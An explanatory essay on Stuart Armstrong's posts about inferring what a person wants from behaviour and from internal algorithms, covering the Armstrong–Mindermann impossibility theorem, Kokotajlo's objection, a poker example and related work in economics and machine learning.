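# Stuart Armstrong's "Figuring out what Alice wants": inferring preferences from behaviour and internal structure

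## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use it when they infer preferences from purchases, and AI researchers need it when they want a machine to serve goals that nobody has managed to write down. But people make mistakes, so a purchase can reflect a lapse instead of a desire. An observer who assumes that people want whatever they choose will conclude that they want their mistakes too.

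Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, took up this problem in "Figuring out what Alice wants", a two-part post published on the forum LessWrong on 17 July 2018. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he called the work "very preliminary" and hoped that something better would soon supersede it. The posts respond to a negative result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) showed that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not determine what that person wants, and argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. In the posts, Armstrong looks for further evidence inside the agent, using a hand of poker as the test case, and in the judgements that people already make about one another.

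### Wants and errors at a lunch counter

Suppose Carla eats every day at a canteen that offers cake or salad. She takes the cake when she eats alone and the salad when her sister joins her. In this simplified example, those two choices make up her *policy*, which is the full map from every situation she could face to what she would do in it. A real person's policy would also include what she would answer if someone asked her what she wanted, so her own testimony is already part of the behaviour.

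A *reward function* represents what an agent wants by giving each action in each situation a numerical score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the person picks the best action, or does so with some random mistakes.

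Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They place a *planner* between the wants and the behaviour. The planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ of a planner and a reward function is a *decomposition* of the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

Carla's lunches fit two explanations of what she wants and what sometimes stops her from acting on it. She may like cake best and be too embarrassed to eat it in front of her sister, or she may want to eat healthily and give in when nobody is watching. An assistant that orders her lunch should bring cake every day if she is embarrassed, and salad every day if she is weak-willed.

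Observing more of a person's behaviour would not settle what they want, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works. That observer can therefore predict everything the person will ever do.

### The theorem and the degenerate pairs

Theorem 1 states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Carla could want cake, salad or a fire in the kitchen, and for each of these some planner would produce exactly the lunches she eats. The second half of the theorem, which is even more trivial, states that for any planner, every policy it can produce comes from at least one reward function. So observing behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that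 could never have produced the observed policy.

Bad decompositions can be simple. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that take only a few symbols each to write. These *degenerate pairs* fit the policy trivially but are useless as accounts of what the agent wants.

**The indifferent planner with zero reward** ignores its reward function, which gives 0 to everything, and outputs the policy. On this account, Carla wants nothing. She just has cake when alone and salad in company.

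Carla's choices are consistent with a greedy planner paired with a reward for following her policy. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for the action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, so Carla gets 1 for cake when she is alone and 1 for salad when her sister is there. Under this pairing, every choice she makes maximises her reward, so none counts as a mistake.

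The **double negation** flips both the reward function and the planner. The reward function $-R_\pi$ gives Carla −1 for every lunch she chooses and 0 for the dish she leaves. The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest reward. When she is alone, cake gets −1 and salad gets 0, so she takes the cake. On this account, Carla always chooses the lunch she hates.

An assistant that assumed the indifferent planner could bring Carla anything. One that assumed the greedy pair would copy her habits, including her lapses, and one that assumed the double negation would bring her salad when she is alone and cake when her sister visits.

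The damage has a lower bound. *Regret* is the value lost by not following the best policy for a reward function:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R,$$

where $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy under $R$ and $V^{\pi}_R$ the value of the policy in use. The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines whose reward signal may be wrong in arbitrary ways. Whatever policy the assistant adopts, some reward function that it cannot exclude gives it at least half of the worst regret that any policy could incur.

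The proof compares a reward function with its negative, which fits the evidence equally well. It uses the reward function with the largest gap between the best achievable total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. If the assistant's policy earns a total of $G$, its regret is $M-G$. Under the negative, the best achievable total is $-m$ and the assistant earns $-G$, so its regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. For example, suppose one point depends on ordering the dish Carla wants for a single lunch. An assistant that simply orders cake risks losing the whole point. One that tosses a coin loses half a point on average whichever dish she wants, and no strategy has a better worst case.

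NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, put the reviews online. One referee objected that the regret result was essentially the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, with the planner in the role of the corrupted signal. The same referee thought the argument about simplicity was the new and important part.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

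Without assumptions, we can learn almost nothing from data. Scientists usually get around this problem with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann use its most general formal version, in which the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). If the strange accounts of Carla needed long programs and the sensible one needed a short program, Occam's razor would select the sensible one.

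The strange accounts need only very short programs. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, and the instruction to do so adds almost no length, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself. The shortest program for Carla's policy becomes the indifferent planner if we add a line that ignores the reward. It becomes the greedy pair if we instead add a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program outputs, plus a short loop that searches for the highest reward. Every degenerate pair is therefore only slightly more complex than the policy.

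What this proves depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Carla has the code "0" and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the wrapping operations add at most a small constant $c$ to the length of a program, and they leave "small" to intuition. They prove that, in a reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within $c$ of the minimum complexity for the policy, and that if a pair $(p,R)$ fits, then $(-p,-R)$ also fits and differs from it in complexity by at most $c$. So if the truth is that Carla wants to be healthy and is weak-willed, the account in which she wants to be unhealthy, and is bad at it in precisely the opposite way, is at most $c$ more complex.

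Two possible fixes do not work well. The first is to count running time as well as program length, but the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy, and the other degenerate pairs are not ruled out either if planners can read the reward function's code. The second is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but still allows mixtures of them, such as a Carla who is an indifferent automaton when alone and a greedy maximiser when her sister is there.

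So far, the razor cannot separate the sensible pair from its rivals by much. A sensible pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "reasonable", is one that agrees with human judgements about who is being rational and when. In the published paper, they explicitly conjecture that the razor actively favours the rivals, because the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the minimum.

They give three reasons to think that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. First, human judgements about bias are very detailed. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the shift was larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get the size of every such effect right in every situation, whereas regret under the degenerate pairs is always zero or constant. Second, the judgements vary between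 cultures, between people and within one person over time, which suggests that a sensible pair contains choices that the policy does not determine. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour, despite a very long search. The NeurIPS referee who praised the simplicity argument complained that the submitted version merely assumed this extra complexity, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation, which is plausible but not a proof.

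### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo challenged this point in 2019, first by applying the same argument to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, $E$, by laws $L$ applied to initial conditions $C$, so that $L(C)=E$. This too has degenerate decompositions. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the only law "then $E$ happens", or the initial conditions could be $E$ itself and the laws could do nothing. Each pair is just $E$ with a small addition. Physicists have not yet found the complete true pair either, and it is complicated. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor is no good for finding the laws of nature. Kokotajlo held that the argument proves too much because it works equally well for physics.

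Kokotajlo then named the possibility that the paper had not excluded. The *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that the sensible pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program for Carla's lunches works by representing a wish to be healthy and a weakness for sugar, and computing what follows. Each degenerate pair would then be a wrapper around that program, so it would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved would still hold, but choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer. On this view, showing that the sensible pair is complex is not enough, because the question is whether anything simpler generates the same behaviour. Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis, but he thought the paper had given little reason to reject it.

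Armstrong answered the physics analogy by saying that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, so with unlimited data and computing power they would be finished. Someone who wanted to serve Carla would still have the whole problem of decomposition to solve. His later post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a joke theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity prescribes. An engineer can safely use the angel theory because it makes the same predictions. Two accounts of Carla's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that maximises one will act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

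Kokotajlo replied, fairly, that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. If the only law is "then $E$ happens", publishing the nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing. So the choice of decomposition matters in physics too, at least for some questions.

Armstrong's stronger reply was that a sensible pair yields both the policy and information about bias, meaning how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted. He compared the pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures. If the second picture is intricate and does not follow from the first, the file must be larger than one that holds only the first. So either there is a simple way to derive the facts about bias from the policy, or the sensible pair is more complex than the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question, because under his hypothesis there is such a simple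 derivation. Armstrong granted that there might be, but said that the claim needs support and that nobody has found one.

Kokotajlo has the stronger argument in this exchange. If the shortest program for Carla's behaviour already contains her wants and weaknesses as working parts, a few more lines of code would print out her biases. Nobody has found those lines, but this is only weak evidence that they don't exist, since nobody has the shortest program for a human's behaviour either. The conjecture may well be true, but it is unproven.

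The rest of the result still holds, because Theorem 1 does not involve simplicity and the proofs about near-minimal complexity do not depend on the hypothesis. Armstrong fell back on the negated pair, which is always close in complexity to the sensible one. How much that closeness matters depends on how one weighs small differences in complexity. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's weight, so a negation that added ten bits would leave the reversed Carla with about a thousandth of the weight of the real one. That is a sizeable margin if the hypothesis is true and the negation adds ten bits rather than one, which depends on the language. But further observation cannot widen it, because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, explanations with identical predictions never change their relative probability.

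### What assumptions buy back

People can tell what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about an agent's values or rationality that go beyond favouring simple explanations and that cannot be learned by observing its behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. Much of inverse reinforcement learning consists of choosing one and working out what follows from it.

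The remaining ambiguity becomes manageable if the observer assumes a particular planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this ambiguity for an agent that plans ahead in a known way, in an environment whose workings the observer also knows. The observer can still assign an arbitrary bonus to each situation, add it (suitably discounted) to the reward when the agent is about to enter and subtract it when the agent leaves, and the behaviour stays the same. Watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments removes this freedom and fixes the rewards up to a constant. When the planner is unknown, no number of environments is enough to do this.

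The problem also arises with less contrived planners. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who learns by trial and error which of several options work, and who mistakes a fixed share of failures for successes. If an option works 40% of the time and the user misreads half of its failures, it seems to work 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time will behave identically, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, this one does not know the environment. The observer can do better if the bias has a known form that depends on belief, as when people overlook the failures of an option they already trust. The observer can then force a run of failures and see who gives up.

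The trade-off between assumption and knowledge is clearest in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies a person who is still finding out what she likes and an observer who sees her actions but not her rewards. It compares two assumptions about how the person learns.

One possible assumption is that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero over time. This mild assumption is enough for an observer to work out her favourite action. If the observer guesses at each step that she likes best whatever she did last, the total loss from acting on those guesses exceeds her own total regret bound by at most 1. The observer still cannot learn how much she prefers her favourite. The proof uses someone who takes the same action every time, such as a Carla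 who always eats alone and always takes the cake. She has no regret if cake is worth everything to her and salad nothing, or if she likes them equally. Whatever the observer predicts, it will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step for one of these two Carlas.

The other assumption is that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she values. Her estimates of the rewards may start out wrong so long as they converge on the truth fast enough. Now her lapses are informative, because how often she takes the worse option reveals how much worse she finds it:

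$$R(\text{cake})-R(\text{salad})=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(\text{cake})}{P(\text{salad})}.$$

If Alice takes cake three times as often as salad, cake is worth about 1.1 more to her than salad if $\beta$ is 1, but only about 0.55 more if $\beta$ is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows $\beta$ can recover the value of every action from these frequencies, once a convention fixes the sum of the values. In their main example, the average error shrinks towards zero with more observations. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of error, and they concede that the model is not a realistic description of a human with limited reasoning ability.

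Changing the sign of $\beta$ and of every reward in the formula leaves all the probabilities the same, so the reversed Carla fits the record of lunches equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring $\beta$ to be zero or positive. This amounts to assuming that Carla does not systematically steer away from what she wants, which no record of her lunches could establish.

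## The poker example: does Alice want money or Bob?

Armstrong granted that his impossibility result can feel abstract because it relies on people who systematically avoid what they want, and such people seem implausible. He therefore offered a more realistic case, which he credited to Xavier O'Rourke, where the observer's difficulty comes from an ordinary disagreement about a hand of cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* builds on this case.

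Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player makes the best five-card hand from two private cards and five shared ones. Bob has raised. Alice doesn't have enough money to raise again, so she can either *call* (match his bet and compare hands) or *fold* (give up the pot). Bob has no further move.

Alice may want to win as much money as possible, or she may want to take Bob home and think he would be more receptive later in the evening if he won big. If she wants Bob, she wants to lose as much as possible in this hand, so the two reward functions are negatives of each other: $R_{\text{Bob}}=-R_{\text{money}}$.

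She can also judge Bob's hand in two ways. The card odds suggest that he almost certainly has the weaker hand. But he has been playing with great confidence, which suggests that he has the stronger one. Her action depends on both her goal and her belief:

| | Alice goes by the odds and expects to win | Alice goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants money** | call | fold |
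| **She wants Bob** | fold | call |

If Alice calls, she is either a money-lover who expects to win or an admirer of Bob who expects to lose. If she folds, she is either a money-lover who expects to lose or an admirer who expects to win. Either action rules out two combinations of goal and belief, but leaves both goals and both beliefs possible.

### How good is Alice's hand?

In Armstrong's original post, Alice holds four tens and can lose only to a straight flush. Armstrong and Mindermann use a different hand in an appendix to their paper. Alice holds K♣ K♥ and the shared cards are 7♥ 10♣ 10♠ Q♣ K♦, so she has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only with the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. Alice can see seven cards, so Bob could hold any of $45\times 44/2=990$ pairs from the remaining 45, and only one of those pairs beats her.

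Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, including Bob's raise, and calling costs 50. If Alice puts her chance of winning at $p$, calling instead of folding changes her expected winnings by

$$100p-50(1-p)=150p-50.$$

If Alice goes by the odds, $p$ is 989/990 and she expects to gain almost 100 chips by calling. If Bob's manner convinces her that $p$ is only 10%, she expects to lose 35. If she wants money, she would call in the first case and fold in the second, and if she wants Bob, she would do the reverse.

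For Alice to be the underdog, Bob's confidence would have to be more than 989 times as likely if he held the tens as if he held anything else. Twenty other pairs would give him a full house that loses to hers, and he could reasonably be confident with any of those. Even if Alice took his manner as proof of a full house or better, and considered all such hands equally likely, the chance that he had the tens would be only 1 in 21. So if Alice expects to lose, she is probably making a mistake, though a very human one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she acts rationally given her estimate of Bob's hand, but not that the estimate is accurate.

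What an observer can learn from a call therefore depends on what he already assumes about Alice's beliefs. If he has no idea how she judges Bob's hand, he learns nothing about her goal from the call. If he is undecided about her goal but 90% sure that she plays the odds, the call makes him 90% sure that she wants money.

### Watching her, asking her and giving her more options

Armstrong argued that watching Alice for longer might not settle the question, because her other behaviour might be ambiguous too. If she mainly wants money, she might still go home with Bob as a consolation prize. She might also have played hard to win money all evening because she mainly wants Bob and thinks he would enjoy a final victory more against a worthy opponent.

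An observer could also ask Alice. Learning her belief would be enough in this hand, since her belief and action together reveal her goal. But people have strong motives to mislead others about both sexual desire and poker strategy. Confessing a desire may make it impossible to satisfy. She might also answer honestly or double-bluff. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests that a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be honest than a worker with a precarious job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. We know this because we already have a model of how people behave.

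The third suggestion is to give Alice more actions, such as another raise. Armstrong agreed that this might help separate the four combinations, but pointed out that a more complex game also allows more complex explanations of her behaviour. If Alice can raise, her beliefs about how Bob would respond start to matter. She might also dislike risk, or want some mixture of money and Bob.

These replies show that a longer record could remain ambiguous, but they don't make that likely. Each excuse covers only a few actions, so an observer who follows Alice for a year will need a great many. So the objection about wider behaviour succeeds for a human Alice.

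### An Alice who is not human

Armstrong conceded this in a follow-up. A human who wants Bob would respond differently to Bob's flirting than one who wants money, and would tell their closest friends different things. The two would also play differently after glimpsing Bob's cards, because both would then know who would win and only their goals would differ. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same concession in a footnote.

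The follow-up describes another agent, who wants Bob but does exactly what the money-loving human would do in every situation. She brushes off Bob's flirting and tells her friends she came for the money. If she sees that he holds the two tens, she folds, although calling would give him the bigger win she wants him to have. It also describes the reverse, an agent who wants money but always behaves like the human who wants Bob. Armstrong called these agents "perfectly plausible" and said they just aren't human according to our models of what that means.

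We rule out the double because we assume that people who want someone usually respond to flirting, that people are mostly sincere with close friends, and that they use what they see. These assumptions are normative, and other people make much the same ones, so they would reach the same conclusion about Alice.

"Perfectly plausible" is too strong a description of the double. The theorem guarantees that she is logically possible, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity supports her plausibility less than one might expect. The negated pair is almost as simple as the original, but negating the money-loving Alice gives someone who wants to be poor and always fails. Wanting Bob is the same as wanting to lose money in this one hand, but not at the supermarket, so negation does not produce the double. One could instead replace the indifferent planner's zero reward with a desire for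 Bob, but that desire would take extra code to describe and would not affect her behaviour.

False beliefs would make the double more human. Perhaps she thinks Bob only falls for people who beat him at cards and ignore him. Plenty of people have believed something like this. But she has to behave like the money-lover even after Bob tells her he is leaving because she ignored him, so she would have to keep this belief whatever the evidence.

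It is also unclear whether the double is a separate agent. In the comments on a later post, *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong wrote that a system's preferences are "an interpretation of that system, not a fact about that system". He said this was true even of a simulation of every particle in a person's brain, and added that most interpretations are stupid. On that view, if the money-loving Alice and her double have identical brains, they are the same woman described in two ways, and the second description is a poor one. If their brains differ, they may really want different things, but an observer would have to examine their brains to find out.

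The later post contains a more believable failure. An alien studying humans notices that they say different things in public and in private, and when emotional and when calm. Her own species is most sincere when emotional and in public, so she assumes that humans are too, and she finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then fawn over them, so she concludes that the praise was sincere. If someone calmly takes her aside to explain the mistake, she discounts the explanation because it was calm and private. If he shouts it in public, other people contradict him, and his calculated outburst sounds odd even to her.

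One reader proposed testing whether people's public or private statements are more accurate about facts they have a motive to lie about. This would help the alien only if she also assumed that people are honest about their wants in the same settings where they are honest about facts. Another reader was surprised by the alien's confidence, and a more cautious alien might well keep both theories open. The story shows how a capable observer could misread people without attributing anything as strange as the double to them, but it does not show that she would get stuck.

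### Beliefs, goals and patience

Economists face the poker problem whenever they try to infer both what people want and what they expect. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from August 2026, the economists Pranjal Rawat and John Rust treat behaviour as the result of three unknowns: the person's rewards, her beliefs about what each action will lead to, and her *discount factor*, which measures how much she cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones.

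In the standard model, as in the Boltzmann-rational one, the frequencies of a person's choices reveal only the differences in value between actions. Those values already combine goals with beliefs. For Alice, let $w$ be the value she puts on winning a chip, measured relative to the randomness in her choices, with a negative $w$ if she would rather Bob had it. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{call})}{P(\text{fold})}=w\,(150p-50).$$

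If she calls about 2.7 times as often as she folds in hands like this one, the right-hand side is 1. She may value a chip at 0.1 and put her chance of winning at 40%, value it at 0.05 and put her chance at 47%, or value it at −0.1 and put her chance at 27%. The table's four combinations are therefore only the corners of a continuous trade-off.

Alice's patience is also unknown. If she gives up 50 chips tonight for a date next week, she may value the date at 100 chips and discount it by 40% for the delay, or value it at 200 and discount it by 70%. Either way, the date is worth 60 chips to her now.

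Larger problems have far more unknowns than observations. With ten situations and two actions, we can observe only ten numbers about a person's behaviour, which are how often she takes the first action in each situation. Her beliefs alone involve 200 probabilities, one for each combination of situation, action and next situation. Of these, 180 can vary freely, since the ten probabilities for each situation and action must add up to one.

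Economists make the problem solvable by adding restrictions. The most common is *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. At the poker table, Alice would then know how often players as confident as Bob hold the winning pair. If they rarely do, her call shows that she wants money. Researchers often assume a discount factor too, though they can sometimes infer it by comparing people who plan over different horizons.

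Even with Alice's beliefs and discounting settled, the observer needs something else to determine her rewards. One option is to assume an *anchor action*, whose reward the observer knows in every situation. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. An observer who sets the reward for folding at zero has assumed that Alice gets no pleasure from letting Bob take the pot, which is part of what the observer was trying to find out. Watching her in a second environment helps only if the observer knows what she believes about both environments.

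Researchers can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, restricted the form beliefs could take, and inferred what servers thought their chances were with each direction of serve. The assumption about the goal is reasonable for professionals, but if a player were throwing the match, the researchers would infer that he had very odd beliefs about serving.

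Rawat and Rust cite a model of this kind that was fitted to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such a success is evidence against any account of people's goals that predicts different behaviour in the new conditions, but it cannot be evidence against Alice's double, who behaves like the money-lover in all conditions.

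### What behaviour predicts in new situations

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Alice would do in every situation. Real observers see an agent in only some situations and must guess what it would do in others. Hidden beliefs make this difficult even when the observer knows the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system that maximises an outcome the observer can measure. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment.

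Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and a hidden trait of the patient affects both. The hospital wants to use the AI on patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Only 40% of the training patients had that level naturally, so the data don't show how the others would respond to treatment at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI could have learned, and both fit the training data exactly. Under the first, treatment A helps 80% of the new patients and B helps 20%. Under the second, A helps 40% and B helps 80%. The AI would choose A if it had learned the first model and B if it had learned the second, and we can't tell from its past behaviour which one it learned.

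The data still narrow the possibilities. The AI's estimate of A's success rate minus its estimate of B's could be anything from −1 to 1 in principle, and the training data restrict it to between −0.4 and 0.8. To rule out B altogether, the observer needs

$$P_A(\text{fixed level, good outcome})+P_B(\text{fixed level, bad outcome})>1,$$

where both probabilities come from the training data. Here the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2. It can exceed 1 only if the level that the drug imposes was already common in training. Watching the AI in further environments can tighten the limits. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer does not know how it interprets the change, no amount of past behaviour rules out either treatment.

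Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, which is one definition of treating that patient fairly. The AI's behaviour is always compatible with believing that group membership makes no difference and with believing that it makes a large one.

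Finally, they drop the assumption that the observer knows the goal. The AI might have come to pursue its own measure of health instead of the one in the records. If its measure counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the recorded one does, the limits on the difference widen to −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption connecting the two measures, the limits return to −1 and 1, and the observer knows no more about which treatment the AI will prefer than before watching it.

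## Inferring Alice's goal from her algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an observer who knows Alice's policy, meaning everything she would do, but nothing about how she decides. Two programs can give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. *Algorithmic equivalence* is the principle of treating such programs as the same, and *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* acknowledges that looking directly at someone's internal model violates it. The violation is useful because anyone who can read Alice's program has information that the theorem excludes, and could find that two people who always act alike want different things.

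In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, from earlier in 2018, Armstrong called this approach "philosophically unsatisfactory" because he had no principled reason for it, only that it gave the right answer in one case.

### A program for playing poker

In the second part of the Alice posts, Armstrong writes out a program that Alice might be running. Its inputs are her own cards, the shared cards and Bob's behaviour during the hand. A function called $h_1$ computes her chance of winning on the assumption that Bob's cards are random. Another function, $h_2$, estimates it from how Bob behaves. A number $a$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the odds:

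$$P_{\text{win}}=a\,h_1+(1-a)\,h_2.$$

If $P_{\text{win}}$ is greater than 0.5, the program returns "call". Otherwise it returns "fold".

Armstrong introduces $h_2$ as Alice's chance of winning, which should fall when Bob looks confident, but later describes it as a number that rises with Bob's confidence. In this report, $h_2$ always falls as Bob looks more confident.

With the full house of kings and tens, $h_1$ is 989/990, or about 0.999. Suppose that Bob's confident manner gives an $h_2$ of 0.2. Changing "greater" to "less" in the test, and setting $a$ to 1 or 0, gives four programs:

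| | $a=1$: only the odds count, $P_{\text{win}}=0.999$ | $a=0$: only Bob's manner counts, $P_{\text{win}}=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Call if greater than 0.5** | call | fold |
| **Call if less than 0.5** | fold | call |

As before, either action fits both goals, but we can tell from the code which one she has. If the test is "greater", she wants money, and if it is "less", she wants Bob. The value of $a$ shows what she believes about this hand.

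Alice's belief can also lie between the extremes. $P_{\text{win}}$ crosses 0.5 when $0.2+0.799a=0.5$, so $a$ is about 0.38. An observer who knows that Alice wants money and sees her fold learns only that $a$ is below this threshold, whereas the program contains the exact value of $a$.

The code still leaves some doubt about her rationality. With 100 chips in the pot and 50 to call, calling gains chips on average whenever her chance of winning is above one third. An Alice with $a=0.25$ puts her chance at 40% and folds, which gives up an expected 10 chips. The 0.5 in her program could reflect either a dislike of risk or a failure to work out when a call is profitable.

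In the comments on his follow-up about a non-human Alice, also called *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong said that he had given two algorithms with the same outputs and different preferences, and that this sidesteps the impossibility result. But the four programs agree only on this hand, so they don't strictly have the same outputs. If Bob looked nervous and $h_2$ rose to 0.8, the money-lover who plays the odds would still call but the admirer who goes by Bob's manner would fold, so watching a few more hands would tell them apart.

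A program for Alice's double would illustrate the point better. Suppose the double wants to attract Bob and has a fixed belief that he is attracted to good players, meaning people who call when they are ahead and fold when they are behind. Her program computes the same $P_{\text{win}}$ and chooses the action more likely to impress Bob. In every possible hand, she calls exactly when the money-lover does, so only the code shows that one of them is thinking about Bob.

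### What the variables mean

This inference relies on the variables' names, but the program would run just as well if $h_2$ were called $x$. Armstrong warned readers about the names as soon as he introduced $h_1$ and $h_2$.

$h_1$ is hard to misread, since it rises as Alice's hand gets better relative to a random one. But all we know about $h_2$ is that it falls when Bob looks confident. Perhaps Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer. Then a value of 0.2 means that he is bluffing and probably has a poor hand, so she expects to win. If $a$ is 0 and the test is "greater", the same code makes her fold on either reading, but we infer opposite goals. On the original reading, she folds because she expects to lose and wants to keep her money. If she thinks he is bluffing, she folds a hand that she expects to win because she wants Bob to have the pot.

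When $a$ is between 0 and 1, the formula is evidence against the bluffing interpretation. Under that interpretation, it would add a chance of winning to a number that falls as that chance rises, so the total would be a poor estimate of anything. When $a$ is 0, we need other evidence.

Armstrong suggests looking at how $h_2$ learns. Suppose it moves a tenth of the way towards 1 whenever a confident Bob turns out to have the weaker hand, and a tenth of the way towards 0 whenever he turns out to have the stronger one. Five bluffs in a row would take it from 0.2 to 0.53, and an Alice who wants money and judges only by Bob's manner would start calling. Because $h_2$ would then reflect how often Alice beats a confident Bob, it would be strange to interpret a low value as an expectation of winning. Interpreting a high value that way would be even easier to justify if $h_2$ took Alice's cards and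 the shared cards as inputs and rose when her hand improved.

This evidence shows what Alice believes, which matters equally to someone who wants to win and someone who wants to lose. To infer her goal from this belief, we must also assume that the last line of the program does what she wants. An Alice who wants Bob, correctly expects to win and calls by mistake every time could be running the same program as an Alice who wants money. We therefore still need a normative assumption after reading the code, but it now covers one simple step, where a systematic mistake is less plausible than it would be somewhere in an unknown mind.

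Armstrong thinks that if an algorithm's internal workings are rich enough and the agent copes well with the real world, only a few interpretations of the algorithm's symbols will make sense. He disagrees with some philosophers, who have argued that nobody can derive the symbols' meaning from the algorithm alone. For example, if a unit in a neural network responds to photos of dogs, including photos very unlike those in the training data, it has at least a superficial connection to dogs, or to dog photos. The poker program is so short that many other interpretations would also fit it.

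### Losing at Codenames

Armstrong's other example comes from Codenames, a word game in which a player called the Spymaster gives a one-word clue and a number, and a teammate guesses which words on the table the clue refers to. Four words are left: Dolphin, New York, Comet and Lice. Bob, the Spymaster, wants Alice to choose Dolphin, so he says "Aquatic, 1".

Alice's program contains a function called `Bob_wordmap`, which measures how far apart two words are in Bob's mind, as she imagines it. If $d$ is the distance it gives, her guess is

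$$\text{answer}=\arg\min_{w}\,d(w,\text{Aquatic}),$$

the remaining word with the smallest distance from the clue. Unfortunately, her map says that New York is the closest, since it is a coastal city, and she guesses New York.

People often make mistakes like this, so nobody would accuse Alice of sabotage. But suppose she updates the map after each round, and every update makes it a worse match for how Bob thinks. For example, if the map puts Dolphin at a distance of 0.5 from Aquatic, she might increase the distance to 0.6 after learning that Dolphin was the answer. Armstrong says `Negative_Bob_wordmap` would then seem a better name for the map. With that name, the same line of code reads as a search for the word furthest from Bob's clue, and Alice appears to be losing on purpose.

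Armstrong thinks we might still be able to say that Alice is trying to win but has a terrible model of her teammate, Bob. This would require more structure around the map. `Bob_wordmap` might be one component of a larger `Bob_model` that Alice uses to think about what Bob will do, that becomes active whenever she sees him, and that is closely connected to her experience of dealing with him. If the larger model is clearly a model of Bob, and the component clearly works as a wordmap in other contexts, the bad map is a failed attempt to understand him.

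The larger model matters because it includes situations outside the game where Alice might use the same reversed map. If she also uses it when Bob asks her to fetch something from the kitchen, and she brings back the wrong thing, she misunderstands him. If she understands his kitchen requests and uses the reversed map only when they play, she is more likely to be losing on purpose.

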